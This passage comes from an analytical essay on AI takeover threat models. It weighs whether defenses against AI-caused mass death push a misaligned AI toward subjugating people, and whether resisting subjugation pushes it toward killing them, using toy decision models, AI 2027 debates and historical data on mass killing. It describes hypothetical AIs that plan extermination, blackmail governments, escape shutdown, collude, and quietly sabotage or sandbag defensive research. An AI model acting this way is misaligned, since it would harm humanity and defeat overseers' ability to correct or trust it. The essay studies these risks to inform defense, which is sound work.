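which never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose this AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. It will cooperate if $0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.50$, which requires a payment $x$ of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with far less aversion to risk would want about $3.94 million, which is still tiny compared with half the universe.

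Such a deal is possible only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. The filters therefore lower the confidence in payment that the middle AI needs from 75% to 40%, and the confidence that the stronger AI needs from 90% to 85%. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be too sure of winning to take any offer, and hopes that deals with earlier, weaker systems would help people align the later ones.

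Even 40% might be hard to reach. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* warns that AIs are very vulnerable when they judge human promises, because humans control so much of what they see. Humans also have trouble checking that an AI keeps its side of a deal. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that payment might persuade an AI to confess to tampering with safety tests, and that people could verify such a confession, but that a promise not to kill anyone seems impossible to verify. It is also unclear whether AI models want anything that people could offer.

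In the comments on Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, readers disagree about how much a misaligned AI would gain by not attempting a takeover. One expects the best peaceful option to be worth almost nothing to the AI, since its values would barely overlap with human ones. Another replies that even an easy takeover can be a bad choice, because the AI might get very rich through trade and law, and the extra gain from seizing everything could be smaller than even a small loss from fighting. Carlsmith thinks there is no clean argument that AIs which cannot take over very easily will try to, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. The model supports a similar conclusion, since when the gap between the value of taking over and the value of refraining is narrow, the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

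### When the odds are wrong or changing

Saklakov gives the two sides no way to bargain. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, observes that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to each side, so any split that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both than fighting. If defenses reduce the AI's chance of winning to 30%, war is worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to humans, and the AI's share in such a split falls to between 24% and 44%. Goldstein argues that war happens when bargaining fails, and identifies three causes of failure that seem especially likely between humans and AIs.

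A defense may fail to deter an AI if the two sides disagree about who would win. AI abilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and both sides have reason to bluff. Humans may also be overconfident, since many doubt that an AI could ever be a real opponent. Errors by the AI matter just as much. If the weaker AI puts its chance of subjugating people at 0.35 when it is really 0.25, it will attack when it should have refrained, and it will win one time in four.

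Whether an AI knows about a defense can also change the result. The weaker AI would not attempt extermination if it knew about the filters, but if it didn't know, it would try and succeed with probability 0.20, so publicity is clearly better in that case. The choice is harder against the stronger AI, because secret filters leave a 0.50 chance of extermination while known ones leave a 0.85 chance of disempowerment. In practice, governments could hardly hide filters in every large building from an AI capable of taking over the world.

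The second cause is a shift in power. A side that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight early, and its rival cannot credibly promise to honor today's bargain later. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a preventive strike. AI abilities may grow fast and in sudden jumps, so an AI deterred by filters this year may have the middle AI's odds next year and attempt subjugation.

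A defensive program shifts power away from the AI, so the program could hasten the attack it is meant to prevent, at least while it is incomplete. An AI might have a 0.60 probability of succeeding by killing people now and a 0.75 probability if it waits a year. If the risk of shutdown is small, it waits. But if governments announce filters that will cut next year's probability to 0.35, and subjugation will have only a 0.40 probability of success, the AI has a reason to attack before the filters are finished.

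The third cause makes a war more destructive once it begins. Human enemies often limit their wars at obvious lines, such as sparing civilians or not using nuclear weapons, because each side can retaliate in kind if the other crosses them. An AI may have no civilians or cities and nothing to fear from a pathogen. In Goldstein's example, both sides get 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one, but a side that holds back against an all-out attack gets nothing. Each side's restraint therefore depends on trusting the other, and that trust may be missing. This makes the model's two routes less distinct. An AI that switches to subjugation may end up killing people on a huge scale when they resist, so a low probability of *attempted* extermination does not guarantee a low death toll.

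Goldstein applies this analysis only to AIs in a wide middle range of power. As the gap in power between the two sides grows, the stronger side eventually has nothing to lose by fighting and so no reason to bargain, just as people do not bargain with the ants they step on.

### Several AIs at once

The model includes only one AI, which gets one attempt. If several AIs can act, a defense has to deter each of them, and the one that values peace least or has the best odds of success will be the hardest to deter. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from confrontation could destabilize an otherwise peaceful world. An AI might also move against humans early to get ahead of a rival, since refraining is worth less if another AI may take control first.

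The forward rate rises when more AIs make separate attempts. Suppose two copies of the middle AI act independently. Without filters, both try to kill, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25², or 0.94. With filters, both attempt subjugation, and that chance is 1 − 0.60², or 0.64. The forward rate is the second chance divided by the first, so it rises from 0.53 for one AI to 0.68 for two. For five it is 0.92, nearly as high as for a single stronger AI. These figures are too pessimistic if a failed attempt alerts people and leads them to shut the others down.

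AIs that work together are more like one stronger AI, with better odds of either exterminating or disempowering humans. But AIs that stay loyal to humans could help stop the rest, which would narrow the capability gap. Carlsmith's hope of avoiding a single all-powerful AI depends on such help, though he warns that the AIs guarding against one system might join it, or might separately stop working for humans.

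## The argument that blocking lethal means leads to subjugation

The argument for forward displacement needs four premises. Writers on AI takeover have disputed all of them, though usually in the course of some other debate:

1. The AI wants secure control, and killing people is only a means to it.
2. The AI has a non-lethal route to control that it prefers to refraining.
3. The defense against killing does not also block that route.
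4. The AI knows about the defense and can change its plan.

If all four are true, and the defense leaves killing less attractive than subjugation, the AI will try to subjugate people instead. The attempt might fail, so the argument supports a forward rate above 0 but not necessarily one close to 1.

### Whether killing is only a means

The first premise does not hold for an AI that would kill people even after it had secure control. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. If so, switching to subjugation would only postpone the deaths.

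Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, doubts that AIs would be so completely indifferent. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that this motive would both exist and be enough to protect people from industrial expansion. Overall, he guesses that a takeover would kill half of all people on average and would cause extinction 25% of the time. Roughly 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, 5 from the struggle for power, and 4 from AIs that want people dead.

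Greenblatt presents these figures as rough guesses. If they are about right, AIs that kill to gain control account for only a fifth of the extinction risk from takeover. They account for a larger share of the deaths, because Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of people on average even if industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning without doing so. This is a problem for the forward argument, because an AI that has to kill people to win probably lacks a good non-lethal route, and a defense against killing may well deter it. If an AI has an excellent non-lethal route, it has little need to kill, and it might have spared people even without filters if it cares about them even slightly. The argument works best for AIs in between,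 which find killing somewhat more useful than subjugation but could manage without it.

### Control first, killing later in AI 2027

The most detailed dispute about these questions, in July 2025, concerned AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had released that April. In its "race" ending, an American company ignores signs that its best AI is misaligned, because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI designs a successor that serves its goals, and the successor wins the trust of officials through useful advice and skillful lobbying. It spreads through the government and the military and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2029 a joint AI called Consensus-1 replaces both AIs. By then most people live on a luxurious basic income and know that they could not resist if the AIs turned on them. In mid-2030 people are in the way of Consensus-1's expanding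 factories, and it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

In this story, humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control passes in December 2027, two and a half years before the killing. The AI has therefore already taken a non-lethal route to power by the time the killing begins.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, challenged the final step of this argument. He argued that several biodefenses together could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner air might reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, which multiplies to 18. Buterin says that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a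 reduction by a factor of 18 would be just enough, but a factor of 10 would not. If tests failed to recognize an engineered pathogen, there would be no warnings, and the remaining measures would reduce transmission only by a factor of 6.

Buterin expects defenses to improve well beyond these figures, especially in a world where AI has already cured cancer. He also thinks that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters in buildings. He claims that a high probability of even partial failure would be a "strong deterrent" to an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he does not predict a clean victory for humans.

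This is plausible as a claim about killing. An AI in such a position has a great deal to lose from a failed attack, but what it would lose is its power over humans. If filters deterred Consensus-1 from attacking, it would go on running the world through the governments it had captured, and people would remain comfortable and powerless. In that case $f$ would be 1, and the AI could take control by the same method, leaving out only the massacre at the end.

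That outcome might not last, since Consensus-1 would still want the land. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments do not cover small killer drones, although he doubts that drones could produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario. If an AI had full control and no other reason to kill people, it could get the land by moving them elsewhere.

Buterin does not rely on filters alone. He lists three conditions that his countermeasures need:

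- Local authorities that are not all the AI's puppets run physical security.
- The AI cannot hack everyone else's defenses and disable them at once.
- The AI does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defenses.

Measures to secure these conditions would mostly be control-specific defenses. By 2030 in the race ending, all three have failed or are close to failing. If they had held, Consensus-1 would probably never have reached the position in which Buterin hopes to deter it. His full program could therefore prevent a takeover, but a government that adopted only the biological part might save its citizens' lives but not their control over their future.

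### Whether the AI could win without killing

Buterin argues that the non-lethal routes are also difficult. Once everyone has highly capable bug-finding tools, he expects software developers to find the flaws in critical code before they release it. To counter manipulation, he proposes that people use AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less intelligent AI analyst on their side. Equipping everyone would take too long in a scenario as fast as AI 2027, but Buterin thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

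Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) by asking who would supply the loyal analysts. No rival in the scenario has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as the leader's, because the Chinese company raced just as hard and its AI is misaligned too. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubted that people build defenses ahead of time at all. He pointed out that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

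Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including biological attack, if a rival company with an aligned AI deployed the countermeasures quickly enough. But he thinks a six-month lag behind the misaligned AI would probably be too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an aligned AI, though he expects alignment work to delay a careful company by more than that. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a six-month lag would matter less, because both a takeover and the rollout of physical infrastructure could take years.

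Having several advanced AIs might not help if all of them were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, worried that the AIs would overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans, since a single defector could expose the rest. Finnveden favors offering AIs such deals but doubts that people would offer enough, or that people could tell which AI was being truthful once the AIs were far more intelligent than humans.

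Kokotajlo agrees that countermeasures could prevent Consensus-1 from achieving total victory in a single strike, but he does not think they would stop it from winning the war. France, for example, might protect its electricity grid and networks from a superintelligent hacker and still lose to an army of robots and drones built with the combined industry of the United States and China. He also admits that real events would probably be messier than the AI 2027 scenario and might look more like a war.

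Kokotajlo and Buterin therefore agree that defenses could make quick extermination much harder. They disagree mainly about who would be in charge afterward. If Kokotajlo is right, better biodefense would leave more people alive under an AI's rule, consistent with the forward argument. If Buterin is right that trustworthy AIs could keep pace with the leading AI, that AI may have no good non-lethal way to take control, and biodefense could help deter it.

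### When the threat of death makes people submit

Defenses against killing may also protect against subjugation because, as Wiblin's blackmail example suggests, people may submit because they fear being killed. This weakens the premise that such defenses have no effect on subjugation.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, gives an example in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). A misaligned AI called Agent-4 escapes an American shutdown order and offers its services to governments around the world. Together with a misaligned Chinese AI, it gains access to conventional weapons and works on biological ones. The two AIs want to kill or fully disempower humans, but they estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They then contact the aligned AI that works for the United States, tell it what they could do, and propose a settlement.

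The misaligned AIs would probably lose an all-out war, but they ask for more than their strength warrants because they know how much the other side dreads mass death. They get the rights to three quarters of space, and the United States and its allies get the rest. Humanity keeps Earth and a share of the future, so it isn't completely disempowered, but the misaligned AIs gain an enormous amount without carrying out the threat.

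If most people had been safe from the biological weapons, the threat would have been less effective, so good filters might have weakened both the AIs' plan to kill people and their best alternative. The same effect could change the result of the choice model. If the filters also cut the middle AI's chance of subjugating people from 0.40 to 0.25, that AI would refrain.

Biodefense can remove most of the extinction risk long before it removes the risk of blackmail. Suppose it reduces the share of the world's population that an attack could kill from 90% to 10%. Extinction would then be very unlikely, but the AI could still threaten to kill about 800 million people, and governments might surrender to avoid far fewer deaths. The AI could also threaten people with weapons that filters don't stop, such as the conventional arms that Agent-4 and its ally have.

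The effect also depends on the kind of biodefense. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie described a four-part plan: personal protective equipment, protected buildings, systems that detect pathogens, and medical countermeasures. Equipment and protected buildings weaken blackmail by keeping people alive. Detection might do more, because if a monitoring network found an engineered pathogen and investigators traced it to an AI, people would learn that the AI was hostile, perhaps while they could still shut it down. An AI that planned to win officials' trust would then lose its best route to power.

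The AIs in AI 2027 do not need such threats, because they gain control through advice, lobbying and economic success. The premise is therefore stronger for an AI that people trust than for one they already know is hostile.

### Why an AI may not need to kill everyone

In the argument so far, a defense turns extermination into disempowerment only if the AI gives up killing. This can also happen if the AI attacks anyway and the defense saves some of the people attacked.

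In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in early 2025 on the blog Windows on Theory, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence because the damage it could do would depend on its power relative to others. For example, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak also expects the damage from an attack to follow an S-shaped curve as the attacker puts in more effort. The curve flattens near the top, so killing the last survivors would be extremely hard.

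In the discussion that followed, Barak suggested that killing 99% of people might take ten times as much effort as killing 90%. Greenblatt thought the ratio was probably closer to two. He also questioned whether the ratio mattered, because an AI might need to kill only 90% of people, or fewer, to take over. Once few enough people were left, an AI with a small share of the world's resources could outgrow them. In his example, an AI that starts with 0.1% of all resources destroys 99.95% of its adversaries and then has about twice as much as everyone left.

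A simple formula extends this example. Suppose the AI begins with a share $a$ of the world's resources and keeps all of it, while humans lose resources in proportion to the number of people killed. The AI has as much as the survivors when the fraction killed is

$$k = 1 - \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

| AI's initial share of resources | Fraction of people killed before the AI matches the survivors |
|---|---|
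| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 0% |

Equal resources do not guarantee victory, so these figures are only a rough guide. Scattered survivors might be unable to fight even if they had more resources than the AI, while an AI that needed human workers might be crippled by killing them. But the table shows why the effect of a defense depends on the capability gap. If a defense ensured that a fifth of humanity survived an attack by an AI with 1% of the world's resources, the survivors would have about 20 times as much as the AI and could well win. If the AI had 25%, the survivors would have only 15% of the original total and could well lose. The defense would prevent extinction in both cases but might prevent a takeover only in the first.

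An attack of this kind could come in stages. Snyder-Beattie mentioned that an AI might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons, then rebuild from the ruins and attack again. Saving some people from the first attack would then prevent extermination only if they also survived what followed.

If they did survive under the AI's permanent rule, the outcome would count as disempowerment, so the forward rate $f$ would be above 0 even if the AI had no non-lethal plan. This would be much worse than the comfortable disempowerment in AI 2027, because most people would be dead.

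Barak agreed that an attack which killed 90% of people would be no comfort. Greenblatt thought humans might win a war against a rogue AI substantially more capable than they were, depending on which AIs they could trust to help them. Neither position assumes that an AI must kill everyone to take over, and a defense designed only to keep some people alive may not prevent a takeover.

### Whether the AI can change its plan

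An AI that learned about the filters too late might attack anyway, and one that needed years to prepare another route might run out of time. Agent-4 and its ally are short of time. They could wait and gather more resources, but the United States has more computing power and would soon build a far stronger AI. They change their plan within days, but they choose to bargain rather than take over.

Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Abram Demski think a trusted AI could get past the defenses much more easily, because it would be helping to build them. Kokotajlo argued that if every superintelligent AI were misaligned, those AIs would be the only ones developing Buterin's protective technology, and they would sabotage whatever interfered with their plans. Demski expected the best AIs to form a coalition that could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor version of it. He added that a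 superintelligent AI would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans had thought of.

Davidson objected that sabotage would be risky for the AI. If people noticed that it had missed an idea it should have had, they could train it to stop holding back, which might also remove its misalignment. He suggested a test in which the AI proposes the 50 most promising defenses and human experts separately make their own list. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Davidson admitted that a company in a race probably wouldn't take so much trouble.

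Kokotajlo doubted that the evidence would persuade anyone, and compared the AI to OpenAI. He said the company could do much more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but people disagree about what it should do, so few treat its omissions as proof of bad intent. A misaligned AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Finnveden replied that a company's staff have far more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI, but said he had been imagining leaders who trusted it.

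Successful sabotage would not produce forward displacement. If the filters secretly failed, the AI could still kill everyone, so the probability of extermination would not fall. The same is true if the AI found another way to kill people. Kokotajlo and Demski are therefore arguing, in much of what they say, that biodefense would not work, rather than that it would push an AI toward subjugation.

Davidson's objection supports the forward argument better than the replies do. If sabotage might expose the AI, and the AI can gain control without killing anyone, its safest choice is to build the filters properly. In AI 2027, people trust the AIs more with each week that passes without a betrayal. An AI that delivered working filters to every large building would earn similar trust, and officials might then give it more authority over the systems it needed to take control.

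## The argument that resisting subjugation makes killing the cheaper option

People could also refuse to give an AI that authority. Suppose a country has command systems that nobody can hack, officials who check an AI's advice against other sources, and towns that can govern themselves if the capital falls. Killing the people of this country might be easier for an AI than ruling them, because ruling them would require watching and coercing millions who won't cooperate.

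The argument for reverse displacement assumes that resistance makes living people hard to control without making them equally hard to kill. It also assumes that the AI can do without their labor and still prefers killing them to refraining. If all of this holds, defenses specifically against control could lead an AI to kill people it would otherwise have ruled.

In the choice model, suppose an AI has a 0.70 chance of taking over by subjugating people and a 0.50 chance by killing them, while refraining is worth 0.30. It attempts subjugation. Control-specific defenses then cut its chance of success by subjugation to 0.40 but leave its chance by killing at 0.50, so it attempts extermination instead. The probability of disempowerment falls by 0.70 and that of extermination rises by 0.50, which makes the reverse rate $r$ about 0.71. The total chance of a takeover falls from 0.70 to 0.50, but a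 successful takeover now kills nearly everyone.

Weaker defenses might have been safer. If the defenses had cut the chance of successful subjugation only to 0.55, the AI would still have attempted it, and people would have faced a 0.55 chance of disempowerment instead of a 0.50 chance of extermination. The result also depends on how much peace is worth to the AI. If peace had been worth 0.55, the full defenses would have deterred the AI, because neither subjugation nor extermination would have been worth attempting.

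### Whether people would fight back

One critic of the estimates in Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths thinks people would fight desperately if they learned that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. The critic therefore sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions of people and lets the rest live. Such an AI would have to care about humans enough to take power by a harder, non-lethal route, but not enough to spare billions of them from the side effects of its industry.

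The critic adds that societies tend to limit the damage from a disaster until their defenses fail, after which deaths rise steeply. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the enemy defeats it, and then massacres can follow quickly.

This reasoning applies to an AI that people can still threaten. If an AI controlled every important weapon and could watch everyone, a rebellion would hardly threaten it, and confining the survivors might take very little effort. The critic also allows that an AI might keep a small number of humans in zoo-like conditions. People might also never fight, as in the race ending of AI 2027.

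The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options as rationally as the choice model assumes. When current systems defy humans, the critic says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating or malicious persona. If more powerful systems failed in the same way, some might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed their own interests. The strength of human resistance would then have little effect on whether they chose killing or subjugation.

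Greenblatt's view that weaker AIs would kill more people further supports the argument that resisting subjugation makes killing the easier option. In Redwood Research's notes, he extends this view to the period after a partial victory. An AI that holds most but not all power may still see humans as a slight threat, and exterminating most of them could improve its chances of staying in charge. Control-specific defenses could produce this situation if they held in some countries and failed in others.

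But an AI in that position might also need human allies, which Greenblatt gives as a reason to kill fewer people. If half the world is resisting, the cooperation of the other half is worth more, and a massacre would show the AI's collaborators what might happen to them later.

### Whether an AI can do without people

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's economy would probably doom itself. People run the power plants and replace broken parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

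AI Impacts argues that an AI trying to learn this work itself could not be confident of its skills without practice, and that people would notice it practicing chip manufacturing far more easily than lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade skilled people to do the work, but it would need all of them, and they are scattered around the world. One reader objected that the argument was made without seriously trying to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so leaves out obvious ways to ease them. The argument also applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since one that did not care about its own future might destroy itself along with humanity.

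Adding this dependence to the example changes the AI's choice. Suppose killing everyone is worth nothing to the AI unless it can keep itself running afterward, and let $q$ be its confidence that it can. Killing is then worth $0.50q$, which beats the 0.40 from subjugation only if $q$ is above 0.80. An AI that is 70% confident values killing at 0.35, so it attempts subjugation despite the defenses. Then $r$ is 0 and the chance of a takeover falls from 0.70 to 0.40. But if stronger defenses cut the chance of subjugation to 0.25, the same AI would choose killing. People would then face a 0.50 chance of death, whether or not the AI could keep itself running afterward.

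When an AI needs people's labor, a control-specific defense can even raise the total chance of takeover. Suppose killing succeeds with probability 0.80 but carries a penalty of 0.25 for the lost labor, while subjugation succeeds with probability 0.60 and carries no penalty. The AI attempts subjugation because it is worth 0.60 and killing is worth 0.55. If people then become harder to rule but no harder to conquer, subjugation carries a penalty of 0.10 and its value falls to 0.50, so the AI tries to kill them instead. The chance of takeover rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and $r$ is 1.33.

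Robots would reduce an AI's need for people, but it would also need the skill to use them. As AI Impacts points out, most humans have perfectly good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, considers it plausible that within 5 to 10 years a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, thinks it might never happen. If Cotra is right, human labor may protect people for only a few more years, and a defense that is safe today could later provoke an AI to kill.

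Research on human governments also suggests that people are in more danger when their rulers don't need their work. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents a model in which mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in large revenues, labor is unproductive, society is polarized, and institutions constrain how the revenues are shared. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups supported the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds. A government funded by oil loses little income when it kills workers, and an AI with enough capable robots would lose even less.

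As long as an AI needs people's labor, they can resist it by going on strike, which gives it little reason to kill them. If power engineers strike, for example, killing them won't restore the labor the AI has lost. Once robots can run the power plants, the AI loses nothing when the engineers strike.

### How human rulers have responded to resistance

Some human rulers have responded to populations that were hard to control with mass killing. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) analyzed 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often depend on local civilians for supplies, so governments have a strong incentive to attack those civilians. Among guerrilla wars, mass killing was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong local support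 or posed a major military threat to the government.

Colonial wars may be a closer comparison, because a much stronger power is trying to establish or keep lasting rule over another people. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, compiled 193 cases of states fighting colonial wars between 1816 and 2003. The colonial powers targeted civilians in 76% of these cases, compared with 31% for states in interstate wars. The predicted probability of targeting civilians was 18 percentage points higher when the opponents used guerrilla tactics. MacDonald explains that civilians are easier to find than guerrillas, so attacking them takes fewer resources than clearing and holding territory. This supports the assumption that resistance can make people harder to rule without making them equally hard to kill.

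How colonial powers governed mattered even more than how their opponents fought. The predicted probability of attacks on civilians was 61 percentage points higher in colonies with large settler populations than in colonies run directly by the colonial power's own administrators. Settlers often wanted land. To clear land for pasture in Queensland, for example, armed farmers poisoned Aboriginal people's crops and kidnapped women and children. An AI that wanted land for factories would have a similar motive whether or not anyone resisted.

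MacDonald argues that direct rule led to fewer attacks partly because better police and intelligence services could defuse conflicts early. An AI might be able to watch people far more closely than any colonial police force could, so it might need little effort to control even a rebellious population.

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and identified two main reasons for attacking civilians. A state that wants to annex territory may kill the people who live there because they threaten its forces or might rebel later. This is close to the argument that resisting subjugation would give a hostile AI a reason to kill people instead. States also attack civilians when they become desperate to win a long war and limit their own losses, as when Britain used a blockade to starve Germany in the First World War.

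Desperation would matter less to an AI that was sure to win. Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that quick victories over much weaker opponents allowed democracies to avoid deliberately targeting civilians in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This fits Greenblatt's expectation about weaker and stronger AIs. But Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that military capacity has opposing effects, since weak armies are more desperate and less able to choose their targets, while strong ones are better able to kill civilians if a government sees some purpose in it.

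The link with guerrilla war is disputed. Krcmaric (2018), in *Varieties of civil war and mass killing*, used a more detailed dataset and found that mass killings were more likely to begin in conventional civil wars than in guerrilla ones. Governments fighting guerrillas may need to win civilians over, while conventional armies can be especially deadly to anyone in their path. The colonial figures are uncertain too. Downes had earlier found that colonial powers targeted civilians in only 29% of a smaller sample of 84 cases. MacDonald attributes most of the difference to a more complete sample and to recent historical work that uncovered abuses in wars once considered restrained.

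### When rulers spare people who resist

Resistance is less likely to end in mass killing when it is nonviolent. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, examined 308 uprisings between 1955 and 2013 that made demands such as the overthrow of a government or independence from it. They counted a mass killing when government-led forces intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians:

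| Type of uprising | Number | With a mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 135 | 92 (68%) |
| Nonviolent | 173 | 40 (23%) |

Nonviolent uprisings were still about three times less likely than violent ones to face a mass killing after Perkoski and Chenoweth accounted for the uprisings' goals and other factors. When a nonviolent movement persuaded members of the armed forces to defect, the odds of a mass killing fell by as much as 88%.

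These movements threatened the governments they opposed, and many of them won. Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that leaders facing unarmed opponents can often give up power without fearing for their lives, so they have less reason to hold on by any means necessary. Leaders who order soldiers to shoot unarmed people also risk a mutiny. In Serbia in 2000, several hundred thousand people gathered in Belgrade to demand that President Slobodan Milošević step down after he lost an election. Members of the police and armed forces refused orders to fire, often saying that the protesters posed little threat.

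Nonviolence may not cause the whole difference, because people might choose it more often where the government is already less brutal. Perkoski and Chenoweth say they cannot fully rule this out, although other research suggests it is not the explanation. They also caution against inferring causes from their results.

The same restraints also seem unlikely to apply to an AI. Sympathy for a crowd would not stop robots from firing unless the AIs controlling them were loyal to humans. A hostile AI could give up safely only if it trusted people not to delete it afterward.

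### Where the comparison with human rulers fails

None of these studies is about extermination. Valentino's definition of mass killing, which MacDonald uses, requires at least 50,000 intentional deaths within five years. That is far more than the 1,000 in the study of uprisings, but still a tiny fraction of humanity. Colonial powers reached that threshold in only 12% of MacDonald's cases.

Rulers who attack civilians usually want the survivors to obey. During a 1911 revolt in Morocco, French officials ordered forces to burn crops until their opponents gave in, and in Malaya, from 1948, the British forcibly resettled nearly 500,000 people to cut off supplies to insurgents. If an AI used violence in this way and then ruled the survivors, the outcome would be disempowerment with a great many deaths. The reverse rate counts only extermination, so it would exclude those deaths.

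For these reasons, the studies could greatly overstate the risk that resistance leads to extermination. But they could also understate it, because human rulers need workers and soldiers and may fear punishment by other countries. An AI might not need human workers or soldiers, and if it were close to seizing effectively all power, it would have no other country to fear. Racism also contributed to colonial violence, and MacDonald found that the predicted probability of attacks on civilians was 46 percentage points higher when a colonial power saw its opponents as racially different. An AI might have no comparable contempt for humans, or it might have strange preferences about them that are just as dangerous.

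The studies also leave out most cases of successful deterrence. A country too well defended to attack does not appear in a list of wars, and people too hard to rule may never be colonized. Data on wars can therefore show which kinds of resistance tend to accompany killing, but not how often resistance stops a would-be ruler from trying, and an estimate of $r$ would need both.

### Being hard to rule and being hard to defeat

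Some kinds of resistance make people harder to rule but not much harder to kill. People might sabotage factories, refuse to follow orders, or keep local governments running after the national one has surrendered. Such resistance gives an AI that no longer needs their labor a reason to exterminate them.

Other defenses are general and prevent the AI from winning at all. They include armed forces it cannot take over, loyal AIs that help find and stop it, and a reliable way to cut its electricity. If such defenses had lowered the AI's chance of succeeding at subjugating people from 0.70 to 0.25 and its chance of succeeding at killing them from 0.50 to 0.20, it would have attempted neither, and $r$ would have been 0.

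The same measure can belong to either group, depending on the AI's plan. If an AI needs a country's missiles both to threaten people and to kill them, secure command systems prevent it from doing either. If it plans to kill people with a pathogen, those systems only make the country harder to rule.

Defenses against both routes can be too weak to remove the AI's reason to attack. Suppose they cut the chance of subjugation from 0.70 to 0.35 and the chance of killing from 0.50 to 0.40. Killing is still better for the AI than refraining, so it attempts extermination and $r$ is 0.57.

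In a game-theoretic model of the Syrian civil war, Kydd finds a similar danger in stopping halfway. Strengthening the rebels only until they matched the government would have led the government to commit more atrocities and prolonged the war. However, making attacks on civilians more damaging to the government could have helped under some conditions.

Air filters and respirators could also keep the AI from switching to killing, by making killing less likely to succeed. If they had cut its chance of taking over by killing from 0.50 to 0.35 in the original example, the AI would still have attempted subjugation after the control-specific defenses lowered that option's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.40.

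## What counterterrorism found when targets were hardened

Terrorists also choose between seizing people and killing them, and governments have often made one kind of attack harder but not others. The best-studied example is airline passenger screening, which became mandatory in the United States in 1973.

### How screening reduced hijackings

The first recorded hijacking of an American airliner was in May 1961. Seven more followed by the end of 1967, and 124 in the next five years, counting failed attempts. From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons. There were 11 hijackings between then and September 1976.

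In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist Landes asked how much of this fall was due to screening, since other things had changed too. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers, which made Cuba, the most popular destination, much less attractive. The authorities had also become better at catching hijackers. In 1968, they caught only 15% within a year. And hijackings fell in other countries, from 174 between 1968 and 1972 to 56 afterward, so perhaps hijacking had just been a fad.

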